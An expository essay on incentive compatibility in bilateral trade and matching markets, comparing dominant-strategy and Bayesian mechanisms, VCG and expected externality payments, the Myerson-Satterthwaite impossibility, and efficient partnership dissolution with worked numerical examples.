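# Dominant-strategy and Bayesian incentive compatibility in double auctions and matching markets, and the welfare each gives up

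## Two meanings of truthful reporting

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to write the rules of a market when participants know things the rule-writer does not. In a double auction, buyers submit bids, sellers submit asks, and a fixed procedure settles who trades and at what price. Matching markets pair buyers with sellers, or students with schools, with or without payments. In both kinds of market, a good outcome depends on private information, which people reveal only when doing so benefits them. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, traced the modern field to a 1972 paper in which Leo Hurwicz introduced incentive compatibility, the property of rules under which participants do best by reporting honestly.

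Economists distinguish two kinds of truthful reporting. Under dominant-strategy incentive compatibility (DSIC), honest reporting is best for each participant whatever the others report. Papers on matching without payments call such rules "strategy-proof." Under Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC), honest reporting is best on average for a participant who holds correct beliefs about the others and expects them to be honest too. DSIC is the stronger standard and gives participants less to worry about, but fewer rules meet it, so a designer who insists on it may have to give up worthwhile trades or find a subsidy. With BIC, the designer has to rely on participants' beliefs.

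### Gains from trade and welfare

The smallest possible market has a seller who owns one indivisible good and a buyer who may want it. The buyer's value v is the most she would pay. The seller's cost c is the least he would accept, which is also what the good is worth to him if he keeps it. Each trader knows only their own number, called their type. The other trader and the market's designer have a prior for it, which is a probability distribution over its possible values. The easiest case to compute is when v and c are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so that every number in that range is equally likely.

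Utility is linear in money. A buyer with value v who gets the good with probability q and pays t on average has expected utility v·q − t. A seller with cost c who gives up the good with probability q and receives s on average gains s − c·q from taking part. This assumes that traders are risk-neutral and that a dollar matters equally to everyone, rich or poor, so a payment from one person to another does not change total utility.

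A trade creates gains of v − c. Welfare is the value of the good to whoever ends up holding it, which is v after a trade and c without one. Since the seller starts with the good, expected welfare equals expected gains plus the seller's expected cost. If both types were public, the good would change hands whenever v exceeds c, and economists call that outcome the first best. In the uniform case, first-best gains average 1/6, so first-best welfare is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3.

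Gains from trade and total welfare can give very different percentages for the same mechanism. If the price is set at 1/2 and the good is sold only when both sides accept, trade occurs in a quarter of all cases. In those cases v averages 3/4 and c averages 1/4, so expected gains are 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, which is 75 percent of the first-best gains. Welfare is 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, or about 94 percent of the first best. A ban on trade achieves none of the gains but still 75 percent of first-best welfare, because the seller keeps a good that he values. If 10 is added to every value and every cost, and the posted price rises to 10.5, the same trades occur and the gains stay at 75 percent of the first best, but welfare rises to 99.6 percent.

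A percentage of welfare means little without the seller's starting value. Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026) explain in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* that a mechanism that secures some share of the first-best gains from trade secures at least that share of first-best welfare, but a guarantee on welfare implies no guarantee on gains. The seller's starting value is never negative and counts in full in both the mechanism's welfare and first-best welfare, so it can only raise the ratio of the two towards one.

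Neither measure depends on payments, so both count money that a broker keeps. If the buyer pays 0.7 and the seller receives 0.4, the remaining 0.3 still counts toward the gains, though neither trader receives it. Babaioff and colleagues treat such money as burned and subtract it to measure the surplus of the two traders alone. The choice depends on whether the person judging the market cares about the broker's income, which in many markets funds the market itself.

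### Direct mechanisms and the revelation principle

People can bargain by haggling, submitting sealed bids or making a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, among other ways. In a direct mechanism, each trader privately reports a type to a coordinator, and a published rule uses the two reports to set the probability of trade, the buyer's payment and the payment to the seller. The revelation principle shows that any equilibrium outcome of another bargaining procedure can also be achieved by a direct mechanism.

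Myerson illustrates it with a good that is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $20 or $100 to the buyer, all equally likely and independent. A mediator asks both for their values, recommends a trade whenever the buyer's reported value is higher, and sets the price halfway between the two reports. If a seller whose true value is $0 expects the buyer to be honest, he averages $30 in profit by being honest himself, since he sells at $10 or $50 with equal chances. If he claims $80, he sells only to the $100 buyer, at $90, and averages $45, so he lies. In one equilibrium, the seller always claims $80 and the buyer answers honestly, so the good sells for $90 whenever the buyer's value is $100. A mediator could produce the same outcome by ignoring the seller's report and recommending a sale at $90 whenever the buyer reports $100, and then nobody would have a reason to lie.

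The same argument works for any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure. A coordinator can ask people for their true types, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and carry out the result. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) explains why people would answer honestly: anyone who gained by lying to the coordinator would also have gained by acting as if he had a different type in the original game, so the original play would not have been an equilibrium. This result is called the revelation principle. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), Allan Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, and several researchers then independently extended it to Bayesian equilibrium. The principle lets theorists find the most that any procedure could achieve by searching only among direct mechanisms in which honest reporting is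 an equilibrium.

The revelation principle guarantees an honest equilibrium, but others may exist alongside it. Myerson's midpoint scheme has three equilibria. In the worst, each trader who is eager to deal pretends otherwise with probability 0.6, so two eager traders fail to trade 36 percent of the time. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the 2007 award likewise notes that conventional double auctions tend to have many equilibria, some with very little trade. Dominant-strategy mechanisms are less exposed to this problem, because a trader whose best report does not depend on the others does not need to guess which equilibrium they are playing.

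### The two conditions and their tests

Write q(r, c) for the probability of trade when the buyer reports r and the seller reports c, and t(r, c) for what the buyer pays. The mechanism is DSIC for the buyer if

v·q(v, c) − t(v, c) ≥ v·q(r, c) − t(r, c)

for every true value v, every alternative report r and every report c that the seller might send. For the seller the condition is the mirror image, with his receipts in place of her payments.

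For the Bayesian condition, average over the seller's cost first. Let Q(r) be the buyer's average probability of trade when she reports r, and T(r) her average payment, both computed from the prior and on the assumption that the seller is honest. The mechanism is BIC for the buyer if

v·Q(v) − T(v) ≥ v·Q(r) − T(r)

for every v and r. An inequality that holds for each c separately also holds on average, whatever the weights, so every DSIC mechanism is BIC under every prior. The converse fails because an average can hide cases in which a lie pays.

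Another of Myerson's schemes for the $0-or-$80 seller works only as long as the reports stay confidential. Two eager traders always trade, at $50. An eager and a reluctant trader trade with probability 5/6, at the reluctant trader's value, and two reluctant traders never trade. An eager seller, whose value is $0, expects $33.33 whether he is honest or claims $80, so honesty is (barely) a best reply. But if he learns before reporting that the buyer has admitted to a value of $100, he expects $50 from honesty and 5/6 × $80, or about $67, from claiming $80.

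Each condition comes with a test that spares the designer from checking every possible lie. Take two buyer types, v and a lower one w, and hold the seller's report fixed. Type v must not want to report w, and type w must not want to report v. Adding the two inequalities makes the payments cancel, as in the proof in *Random Double Auction* (2021), and leaves

(v − w)·(q(v, c) − q(w, c)) ≥ 0.

Under DSIC, a buyer with a higher value must trade at least as often as one with a lower value, whatever the seller reports. Under BIC, the same algebra applies to averages over the seller's reports, so the requirement applies only to Q, the buyer's average probability of trade. Similarly, a seller's probability of trade must not rise with his reported cost, for every report of the buyer under DSIC and on average under BIC.

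The same pair of inequalities also pins down the payments. Let u(v, c) be the honest buyer's utility. Rearranged, the inequalities confine the difference u(v, c) − u(w, c) between (v − w)·q(w, c) and (v − w)·q(v, c). Shrink the gap between the types and the slope of u has to equal the probability of trade. Adding up the slopes from the lowest type, here zero, gives the payment formula for DSIC:

t(v, c) = v·q(v, c) − ∫₀ᵛ q(z, c) dz − u(0, c).

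For BIC the formula is T(v) = v·Q(v) − ∫₀ᵛ Q(z) dz − U(0), where U(0) is the lowest type's average utility. The integral is the buyer's information rent, the utility the mechanism must leave her so that she does not imitate lower types. Monotonicity and this formula together are also sufficient for incentive compatibility, because a buyer who reports r instead of v loses the integral of q(z, c) − q(r, c) from r to v, which cannot be negative when q rises with the report.

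When trade is a yes or no and nobody pays without a trade, the DSIC formula reduces to a price that the buyer's own report cannot change. She pays the lowest report at which she would still have traded, and the seller receives the highest cost at which he would still have sold. Di Gregorio, Fusco and colleagues (2026) state in *Private Learning in Bilateral Trade* that a deterministic mechanism is DSIC with voluntary participation if and only if its set of trading pairs is monotone and its payments are these thresholds. The set of trades therefore determines the payments. The Bayesian formula fixes only the average payment, T, which the designer may spread over the seller's reports in any way.

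A mechanism can be BIC but not DSIC for two separate reasons. First, its trades may be monotone in the report on average but not in every case. *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation*, by Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues, gives an auction with two bidders, each equally likely to have a low or a high value. When the types match, each bidder wins with probability 1/2. When they differ, each wins with probability 1/4, and otherwise nobody gets the good. A bidder's average chance of winning is 3/8 with either type, so the rule can be made BIC. But against a low rival, raising one's reported type cuts the chance from 1/2 to 1/4, so no payments can make honesty dominant. Giving each bidder a 3/8 chance in all four cases keeps the same averages and makes truthful reporting dominant with suitable payments, an instance of a general equivalence theorem. Second, the trades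 may be monotone in every case, but the buyer's payment may be right on average and wrong in particular cases.

Some mechanisms are DSIC for one side and only BIC for the other. The usual example is a buyer who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The seller does best to accept any offer above his cost, whatever he believes. The buyer weighs a lower price against a lower chance of acceptance. If her value is 0.8 and the seller's cost is uniform on [0, 1], she offers 0.4. *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (Dobzinski and Shaulker, 2026) considers mechanisms without lotteries in which the buyer's payment goes to the seller. It shows that every such mechanism in which only the seller has a dominant strategy amounts to an offer of this kind, chosen by the buyer from some permitted set.

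A mechanism that uses a lottery can be DSIC in two ways. It is universally truthful if honesty is a dominant strategy for every outcome of the lottery, as when the designer draws a posted price at random. It is truthful in expectation if honesty is best only on average over the lottery, whatever the others report. Truthfulness in expectation depends more on the assumption that traders are risk-neutral.

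### One trading rule with two ways to pay

Suppose the seller's cost c is uniform on [0, 1], the seller reports it honestly, and trade occurs when c is below the buyer's report r. In version A, the buyer pays r²/2 whether or not she gets the good. In version B, she pays c if she trades and nothing otherwise. Both versions use the same trading rule, which is monotone in r for every c.

The average payments are identical as well. Under the prior a report of r trades with probability r, so Q(r) = r, and the Bayesian formula with U(0) = 0 gives T(v) = v² − v²/2 = v²/2. Version A charges that number directly. Version B charges c whenever c is below v, which also averages v²/2. For a buyer with v = 0.8 the two versions look like this:

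| Seller's cost | Trade | A: pays | A: net utility | B: pays | B: net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | yes | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | yes | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | no | 0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all costs | 80% of the time | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Honesty is a best reply in both versions if the buyer believes the prior. In A, her expected utility from reporting r is 0.8r − r²/2, which is highest at r = 0.8. If she instead thinks that costs are uniform on [0, 0.5], she expects a report of 0.5 to trade for certain, and a higher report would only raise her payment. She reports 0.5 and pays 0.125, expecting a utility of 0.675 instead of the 0.48 she would expect from honesty. If the true distribution is still uniform on [0, 1], the good no longer trades when c is between 0.5 and 0.8. The lost gains average 0.045 out of a possible 0.32, about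 14 percent, and the buyer bears that loss.

Wrong beliefs can also raise reports. A buyer with v = 0.4 and the same mistaken belief reports 0.5, above her value, because she believes her chance of trading rises faster than the fee. She then sometimes gets the good from a seller who values it more than she does. For a general belief with density f, the best report in version A solves v·f(r) = r. Truthful reporting, r = v, satisfies this for every v only if f equals 1 throughout, which is the original prior that A's payment rule was built for.

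A buyer cares about the distribution of reported costs, so it makes no difference to her whether she is wrong about the seller's costs or about his honesty. If he exaggerates, the distribution differs from the one she expected, just as it would if her prior were wrong. Dobzinski and Shaulker warn that a Bayesian mechanism can lose all its guarantees when information on one side is slightly wrong.

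In version B, the buyer's report decides only whether she trades, at a price she cannot influence. Reporting more than her value of 0.8 would add purchases at prices above 0.8, and reporting less would forgo purchases that she wants. She therefore reports honestly whether she thinks costs are uniform on [0, 1], uniform on [0, 0.5], or exactly 0.3, or has no idea what they are.

### Honest whatever the others' types

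Some papers use a third condition, ex post incentive compatibility. It requires that honest reporting be best for each participant whatever the others' true types are, provided the others report honestly. A participant needs no beliefs about the others' types, but she must expect them to report honestly.

When values are private, meaning that the good's worth to the buyer does not depend on what the seller knows, this condition coincides with DSIC. If a seller reports 0.5, the buyer's trade, payment and value are the same whether or not the report is true. Every possible report is the honest report of some possible seller, so if truthful reporting is best for the buyer against every honest seller, it is best against every report.

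Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility (DSIC) and ex post incentive compatibility differ when the seller knows something that affects the buyer's value, such as the quality of a used car. Suppose the car is worth 0.4 to the buyer for its looks, plus a quality term that only the seller observes. If the true quality is 0.2 and the seller reports 0.5, the mechanism treats the buyer's value as 0.9 and may sell her the car for 0.8, when it is worth only 0.6 to her. She reported honestly but would have done better to understate how much she values its looks. *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* (2018) gives this as the reason DSIC is unattainable in such settings, and treats ex post incentive compatibility as the strongest available condition. Every DSIC mechanism is ex post incentive compatible in any setting, as *Interdependent Bilateral Trade* (2025) notes, so an impossibility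 result for ex post incentive compatibility also applies to DSIC.

### Who may walk away, who covers a shortfall, and when

Besides eliciting truthful reports, a mechanism must make traders willing to take part, and someone must cover any gap between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives. Both requirements can apply ex ante, before anyone knows their own type; interim, when each trader knows their own type but has only a prior for the other's; or ex post, when all types are known.

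Voluntary participation means that no trader does worse than by staying out. Version B satisfies it ex post, since the buyer never pays more than her value. Version A satisfies it only at the interim stage. A buyer with v = 0.8 expects to gain 0.32 when she enters, but she regrets entering whenever c turns out to be above 0.8. If version B also charged an entry fee of 0.1, a buyer who had to commit before learning her value would accept, because she expects to gain 1/6 from trading. A buyer who already knows her value expects v²/2, so she would enter only if v is at least about 0.45. Myerson and Satterthwaite impose the interim condition and say that they do not require the ex post one. DSIC mechanisms are usually required to satisfy the ex post condition, which, like DSIC itself, does not depend on traders' beliefs.

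Which mechanism traders prefer also depends on whether they have learned their types. In Myerson's scheme with probability 5/6, a trader's expected profit is $16.67 before types are known, $33.33 for an eager type and nothing for a reluctant one. In an alternative scheme, an eager and a reluctant trader who meet trade with probability 1/2 at the eager one's full value, which gives the eager type $25 and the reluctant type $5, or $15 ex ante. Everyone would vote for the first scheme before learning their type, but every reluctant trader would vote for the second afterwards. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, distinguish six notions of efficiency, according to the stage at which a rule is judged and whether the limits set by honest reporting count. They give an example of a rule that is efficient within those limits but that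 the participants might still reject unanimously.

Budget conditions also vary in strictness. Exact budget balance means that the buyer's payment equals the seller's receipt in every case. A looser condition forbids a deficit in any case but lets a broker keep a surplus. The loosest, balance on average, requires only that the expected deficit be zero or less, so individual cases may produce a deficit or a surplus. With independent types, the difference between the strictest and loosest conditions hardly matters for Bayesian mechanisms. As Babaioff and colleagues recount, the designer can rearrange the payments of any mechanism that balances on average so that it balances exactly, without changing any trades or lowering the traders' expected utility. This rearrangement uses the freedom in the Bayesian payment formula, which DSIC mechanisms lack, and no comparable conversion is known for them.

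The second best is the highest expected gains that any mechanism can achieve with Bayesian truthfulness, interim participation and no expected deficit. *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets* (Liu, Qin and Wang, 2026) uses the term in this sense. The gap between the first best and the second best is the welfare lost to private information under the most permissive of the usual standards.

Version B in the example above makes every worthwhile trade and gives the buyer reason to report truthfully whatever he believes about the seller, but it assumes that the seller is truthful. For truthful reporting to be a dominant strategy for the seller too, he must receive the highest cost he could have reported and still sold, which is the buyer's report. With v = 0.8 and c = 0.5, the buyer pays 0.5, the seller receives 0.8, and someone else has to cover the budget deficit of 0.3.

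## Making every worthwhile trade: subsidies, fees and voluntary participation

If the good must change hands whenever v exceeds c, the designer can choose only the payments. Under the DSIC payments for this rule, which are the thresholds from the end of the last section, the buyer pays c, the seller receives v, and an outsider covers the difference, v − c, on every trade. The subsidy therefore equals the entire first-best gain, which averages 1/6 in the uniform case.

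### Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments

Economists call these the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments. Krishna and Perry (1998), in *Efficient Mechanism Design*, trace them to William Vickrey's 1961 auction, Edward Clarke's 1971 scheme for public goods and Theodore Groves's general version of 1973. Each participant pays, or is paid, for the effect that his or her presence has on everyone else. If trade occurs, the buyer therefore pays c, the seller's value for the good, and the seller receives v, the buyer's value. Each trader gains v − c, the whole gain from trade, and so wants trade to occur exactly when that gain is positive. Honest reporting brings that about whatever the other trader reports.

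The designer can try to recover the subsidy through fees. The buyer's fee, h(c), may depend on the seller's report but not on her own, or she would have a reason to lie. Likewise, the seller's fee, k(v), may depend only on the buyer's report. The DSIC payment formula allows no other fees, because it leaves only the utility of the lowest type free to vary with the other trader's report. Holmstrom (1979) proved the same uniqueness for any convex set of possible preferences, which covers the single-number preferences used here.

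Exact budget balance would require the two fees to add up to the subsidy in every case:

h(c) + k(v) = max(v − c, 0).

No pair of fees can do this. The fees must total 0 when v and c are both 0 and when both are 1. Together these two cases use each of h(0), k(0), h(1) and k(1) once, so the four fees add up to 0. But the fees must total 1 when v = 1 and c = 0, and 0 when v = 0 and c = 1. These cases also use each of the four fees once, so the same fees would have to add up to 1.

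Krishna and Perry credit Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont (1977) with the general result that efficient dominant-strategy mechanisms cannot always balance the budget. There are exceptions for other collective decisions, but not for the sale of one indivisible good. *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, 1979) mentions one, in which utility functions have a particular quadratic form.

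The argument about the four fees does not depend on voluntary participation. But if the designer can compel both traders to take part, she can at least avoid a deficit. In the uniform case, she can charge the buyer a fee of 1/2 − c whenever c is below 1/2, and the seller a fee of v − 1/2 whenever v is above 1/2. When the two types lie on opposite sides of 1/2 and trade is worthwhile, these fees make the good sell for 1/2. When both types lie on the same side, the fee exceeds the subsidy. For example, if v = 0.7 and c = 0.9, there is no trade, but the seller still pays 0.2.

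The outsider now collects 1/12 on average, half of the average gains from trade, and no other fees that rule out a deficit can reduce that amount. To see why, suppose v always equalled 1 − c. Each fee depends on only one type, so its average would not change. But the gains would average 1/4, and the fees must cover the gains in every case, so together they must average at least 1/4. When the types are independent, the gains average only 1/6, so at least 1/12 is left for the outsider.

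Fees cannot remove the need for a subsidy when participation is voluntary. A buyer with v = 0 or a seller with c = 1 never trades, so any positive fee makes them worse off than staying away. Under ex post participation, neither fee can ever be positive, and the subsidy is at least v − c in every case. Under interim participation, each fee may be positive in some cases but not on average, so the subsidy still averages at least 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite credit Vickrey with showing that honesty as a dominant strategy, efficient trade and no outside subsidy are incompatible. The example with compulsory fees shows that this result also requires voluntary participation.

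### The expected externality mechanism

Requiring only Bayesian truthfulness makes exact budget balance possible. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, and independently Kenneth Arrow, proposed the expected externality mechanism, which achieves this balance, in papers published in 1979. Under VCG payments, the buyer pays what the trade actually costs the seller. In the expected externality mechanism, she pays what her report costs the seller on average under the prior, and the money goes to him instead of to an outsider.

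In the uniform case, a buyer who reports v takes the good from every seller with c below v. Their costs, averaged over all sellers, come to v²/2, and that is her charge. It is the same charge as in version A of the earlier example. A seller who reports c hands the good to every buyer with v above c, and the benefit to buyers averages (1 − c²)/2, so he earns that amount. Since each sum depends on one report only, one trader can pay both to the other without disturbing anybody's incentives. The buyer pays the seller

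(1 − c²)/2 + v²/2

whether or not they trade. With v = 0.8 and c = 0.5 the payment is 0.695, and with v = 0.3 and c = 0.9 she pays 0.14 for nothing.

Honest reporting is best on average for both the buyer and the seller. The buyer faces the same choice as in version A, since she cannot influence the rest of the payment. A seller with cost c who reports r expects (1 − r²)/2 − c(1 − r), plus a part he cannot influence, and the total is highest when r = c. Every worthwhile trade takes place, and no outsider pays or receives any money.

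But some buyers would rather stay away. An honest buyer expects v²/2 − 1/3, so with v = 0 she expects to lose 1/3. An honest seller expects 1/6 + (1 − c)²/2, so even with c = 1, when he never sells, he expects to gain 1/6. A fixed side payment from the seller to the buyer would not affect the incentives, but no such payment makes everyone willing to join. Every buyer would join only if it were at least 1/3, and every seller only if it were at most 1/6, which leaves a gap of 1/6 again.

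A side payment of 1/4 splits the shortfall evenly. Before learning their types, both traders would sign up, since each would expect to gain 1/12. After learning them, buyers with values below about 0.41 and sellers with costs above about 0.59 would refuse. Bayesian truthfulness therefore allows every worthwhile trade at no cost to anyone else if both traders can commit before learning their types. The table compares what the parties pay under three efficient mechanisms.

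| v and c | Trade | VCG: buyer pays, seller receives | VCG with compulsory fees: buyer pays, seller receives | Expected externality with side payment: buyer pays seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.5 | yes | 0.50, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.445 |
| 0.8 and 0.1 | yes | 0.10, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.565 |
| 0.4 and 0.2 | yes | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 0.7 and 0.9 | no | 0, 0 | 0, −0.20 | 0.09 |

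The payments in the last column work only for traders who believe the prior. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet prove their result under an independence condition, which says that a participant's beliefs about the others do not depend on his own type. They call this very restrictive, because it makes everyone's true beliefs common knowledge. They also show that a weaker compatibility condition on beliefs is enough when each participant has finitely many possible types. Under either condition, the designer has to know what the traders believe, which plain VCG payments do not require.

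### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

The shortfall of 1/6 is not specific to the expected externality mechanism. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no Bayesian truthful mechanism can make every worthwhile trade and satisfy interim voluntary participation without a subsidy. Their proof compares the total utility that honest reporting requires with the gains available.

Let F(z) be the probability that the seller's cost is below z, and G(z) the probability that the buyer's value is. Suppose first that both types range over the same interval. If every worthwhile trade happens, a buyer with value v trades with probability F(v). By the payment formula, her expected utility is that of the lowest type, call it U, plus the integral of F(z) from the bottom of the interval up to v. The term F(z) counts for every buyer whose value exceeds z, so on average over buyers her utility is

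U + ∫ F(z)(1 − G(z)) dz.

Similarly, a seller with cost c trades with probability 1 − G(c), and his utility rises at that rate as his cost falls. If W is the utility of the highest-cost seller, sellers' average utility is W + ∫ F(z)(1 − G(z)) dz.

The expected gains from trade are equal to the same integral. A trade's gain, v − c, is the length of the stretch between c and v, and F(z)(1 − G(z)) is the probability that the point z falls inside it. Adding up over all z gives the average length. Each trader's information rent therefore uses up the whole of the expected gains, and there are two traders. Their combined utility is the gains plus any subsidy, so

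subsidy = expected gains + U + W.

Voluntary participation requires U and W to be at least zero, so the subsidy is at least as large as the expected gains from trade. In the uniform case, these gains are ∫ z(1 − z) dz = 1/6.

When the two intervals differ, the smallest subsidy is the integral of F(z)(1 − G(z)) from the buyer's lowest value to the seller's highest cost, and it is smaller relative to the gains from trade. If costs are uniform on [0, 1] and values uniform on [1/2, 3/2], the subsidy is 13/48, or about 0.27, against expected gains of 25/48. If values start at 1, no subsidy is needed, because both sides would always accept a posted price of 1.

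Myerson and Satterthwaite also find that in the uniform case, without a subsidy, v − c must average at least 1/2 over the trades that take place, whatever the bargaining procedure. It averages only 1/3 over all worthwhile trades, so some trades with small gains must be given up. The second-best problem is to choose which ones.

The theorem assumes independent types, utility that is linear in money, overlapping ranges of v and c, and a positive probability density throughout both ranges. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the density assumption fails and efficient trade is possible. The seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, with equal chances. The only worthwhile trade is between the seller with cost 1 and the buyer with value 3, and a posted price of 2 achieves it. This mechanism is even DSIC, with exact balance and ex post participation. No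 buyer has a value between 0 and 3 and no seller has a cost between 1 and 4, so a price of 2 prevents no worthwhile trade. If even a small probability is spread over the whole of both ranges, efficiency is again impossible.

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, extended the budget test to arbitrary independent priors, with or without densities.

The theorem also depends on linear utility. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, instead assume that the good is normal, meaning that people want it more as they grow richer. They show that efficient trade is then possible if the traders' utility does not respond too strongly to their private information, and they give natural examples in which it is possible even when the response is strong. The theorem may therefore matter less for a house, where wealth affects what people will pay,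 than for a small purchase, though this is a conjecture about where the assumption fits, and the size of the effect would depend on the case.

### No saving from the weaker standard

Krishna and Perry proved that Bayesian mechanisms need at least as large a subsidy as VCG, even though they allow more freedom in setting payments. Their proof starts from payoff equivalence, which means that once the trading rule is fixed, the designer can only move a participant's whole utility schedule up or down. When each participant's private information is a single number, this follows from the Bayesian payment formula.

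The designer can lower a participant's payoffs only until the type that gains least from joining, which Krishna and Perry call the "most reluctant" type, gains nothing. They construct a VCG mechanism that reaches this limit for every participant. Any other efficient mechanism with voluntary participation must give the most reluctant type at least as much and therefore, by payoff equivalence, must give every type at least as much. So no efficient Bayesian mechanism with voluntary participation can collect more money on average, or run a smaller expected deficit. The most reluctant buyer has the lowest value, and the most reluctant seller has the highest cost. If values and costs both lie on [0, 1], the buyer pays c and the seller receives v when they trade. If values lie on [1/2, 3/2] and costs stay on [0, 1], the buyer pays the higher of c and 1/2, and the seller receives the lower of v and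 1.

This also gives a shorter proof of the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem. The VCG mechanism that collects the most money loses v − c on every trade between traders with types on [0, 1], so every alternative loses money too. *Asymptotically Optimal Market Mechanisms* (Tatur, 2001) uses the same result to find the smallest deficit with many buyers and sellers, which tends to a constant as the market grows.

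A designer who insists on every worthwhile trade and on voluntary participation therefore pays no more on average for dominant strategies. The advantage of the Bayesian mechanism is that its subsidy can be constant. If an outsider contributes a fixed 1/6 to the expected externality mechanism, the buyer can receive 1/3 while the seller gives up 1/6, and everyone is willing to join. Under VCG the subsidy is v − c, which is zero half the time, above 1/6 about 35 percent of the time, and can come close to 1. An agency with a fixed budget may prefer the constant subsidy, but it has to trust the prior to get it.

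Krishna and Perry assume that the possible types form a convex set, which for single numbers means an interval without gaps. Their example of a gap is an auction between two bidders, the first with a value uniform on [0, 3] and the second with a value uniform on [0, 1] and [2, 3] together. The seller can run a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the loser's bid, and charge the second bidder an entry fee of 1/6 whenever he reports a value of 2 or more. He still reports honestly, because if he pretended to have a value of 1, he would lose at least as much on average by winning less often. The seller earns more than under VCG, but truthful reporting is not a dominant strategy. She could make it one and earn just as much by replacing the entry fee with a higher price. When the second bidder reports 2 or more, he would pay 2 if his rival's bid falls between 1 and 2, which also raises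 his average payment by 1/6.

### Partners who each own a share

In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, the seller owns the whole good. In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) studied the case where several people own shares of an asset and one should buy out the rest, as when a couple divorces or heirs divide an estate. Each partner privately knows what the whole asset is worth to him, and the values are drawn independently from the same distribution.

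Suppose two partners have values uniform on [0, 1] for an asset, and the first owns a share r while the second owns 1 − r. Efficiency gives the whole asset to the partner with the higher value, so a partner with value v wins with probability v. Keeping his share would be worth r·v to the first partner, so his gain from taking part changes at the rate v − r as v rises, and it is smallest at v = r. At that value he expects to end up with the share he started with, so on average he neither buys nor sells.

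A partner with any other value must gain (v − r)²/2 more than this worst-off type. Averaged over his values, and added to the same sum for the other partner, the information rents come to

1/12 + (r − 1/2)².

The higher of the two values averages 2/3 and the original holdings are worth 1/2 on average, so the average gain is 1/6, whatever r is. The gains cover the rents as long as (r − 1/2)² is at most 1/12, so the partnership can dissolve efficiently if neither partner owns more than about 79 percent. With r = 1 the rents are 1/3 and the shortfall is 1/6, as for the buyer and the seller. A sole owner gains by exaggerating his value because he knows that he will be selling, whereas an equal partner may turn out to be the buyer and lose money by exaggerating.

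Cramton and colleagues prove that equal partners can dissolve their partnership efficiently under any distribution with a positive continuous density, and that a sole owner can never sell efficiently, however many potential buyers there are. In the uniform case, the largest share compatible with efficiency rises slowly with the number of partners, to 82 percent with 20 partners and 88 percent with 200. They also give a bidding game that dissolves the partnership efficiently whenever that is possible. With two partners, the higher bidder gets the asset and each pays his own bid to the other. The equilibrium bid in the uniform case is v²/2, which is again the expected externality payment. If the shares are unequal, the smaller owner first pays the larger one a fixed sum, which is 0.1 for a split of 70 to 30.

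An equal partner with v = 1/2 wins half the time, which is worth 1/4 to him. He pays 1/8 and receives 1/6 on average, so his expected payoff is about 0.29, compared with 0.25 from keeping his half share. Every other type gains more.

Dominant strategies let the partners keep part of the gains. Krishna and Perry's mechanism, which treats a partner with value 1/2 as the most reluctant to join, makes honesty dominant for two equal partners, gives each a reason to join at the interim stage and never runs a deficit. If the values are 0.9 and 0.3, the partner with the higher value buys the other's half for 1/4. If they are 0.9 and 0.7, he pays 0.45, the other partner receives 0.25, and the remaining 0.20 must leave the partnership. The payments are those of VCG with compulsory fees, adjusted for each partner's half share, so the average loss is again 1/12, half of the gains. The partners keep all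 of this money in the Bayesian bidding game.

The side payments in that game depend on the distribution of values. Cramton and colleagues regret this, because the partners probably know the distribution better than the designer does. When the partners own equal shares, the designer needs no side payments. She can use a sealed-bid auction and divide the winner's payment equally among the partners, though bidders still need beliefs about each other's values to choose their bids. With two partners and uniform values, such an auction works only if neither partner owns more than 57.7 percent.

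Their result also counts against handing out assets by lottery, as the US Federal Communications Commission proposed for cellular telephone licences. The winner becomes the sole owner, and reselling the licence is then subject to the Myerson-Satterthwaite problem. The three economists argue that the applicants would do better to treat themselves as equal partners before the draw and bid for the licence among themselves.

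### How much the designer would have to know

A designer who wants dominant strategies without a subsidy could also look for better information about the largest total gain that the participants in her particular case could achieve. Nakamura (2026), in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, worked out how much of this information she would need in collective decisions with a status quo. One example is a boundary dispute between two neighbouring landowners, who can agree on a settlement and compensate each other in money.

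With two participants, it is enough to know a number r such that any gain from trade lies between r/2 and r. In a sale, the mechanism offers the good to the buyer at c + r/2 and buys it from the seller at v − r/2. Each trader gains v − c − r/2, which is never negative because the gain from trade is at least r/2. The outsider keeps the difference between the two prices, r − (v − c), which is never negative because the gain from trade is at most r. If v = 0.8, c = 0.5 and r = 0.4, the buyer pays 0.7, the seller receives 0.6 and the outsider keeps 0.1.

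The factor of two in the bounds comes from the incentives. For honesty to be a dominant strategy and utilities to be equal, each trader must receive the gain minus a fixed amount. That amount can't exceed the smallest possible gain, or somebody would refuse to take part. It also can't be less than half of the largest possible gain, or the traders together would receive more than the gain. Nakamura proves that no coarser information of any kind is enough. For n participants the lower bound rises to r(n − 1)/n, so the designer needs a more precise estimate in larger groups.

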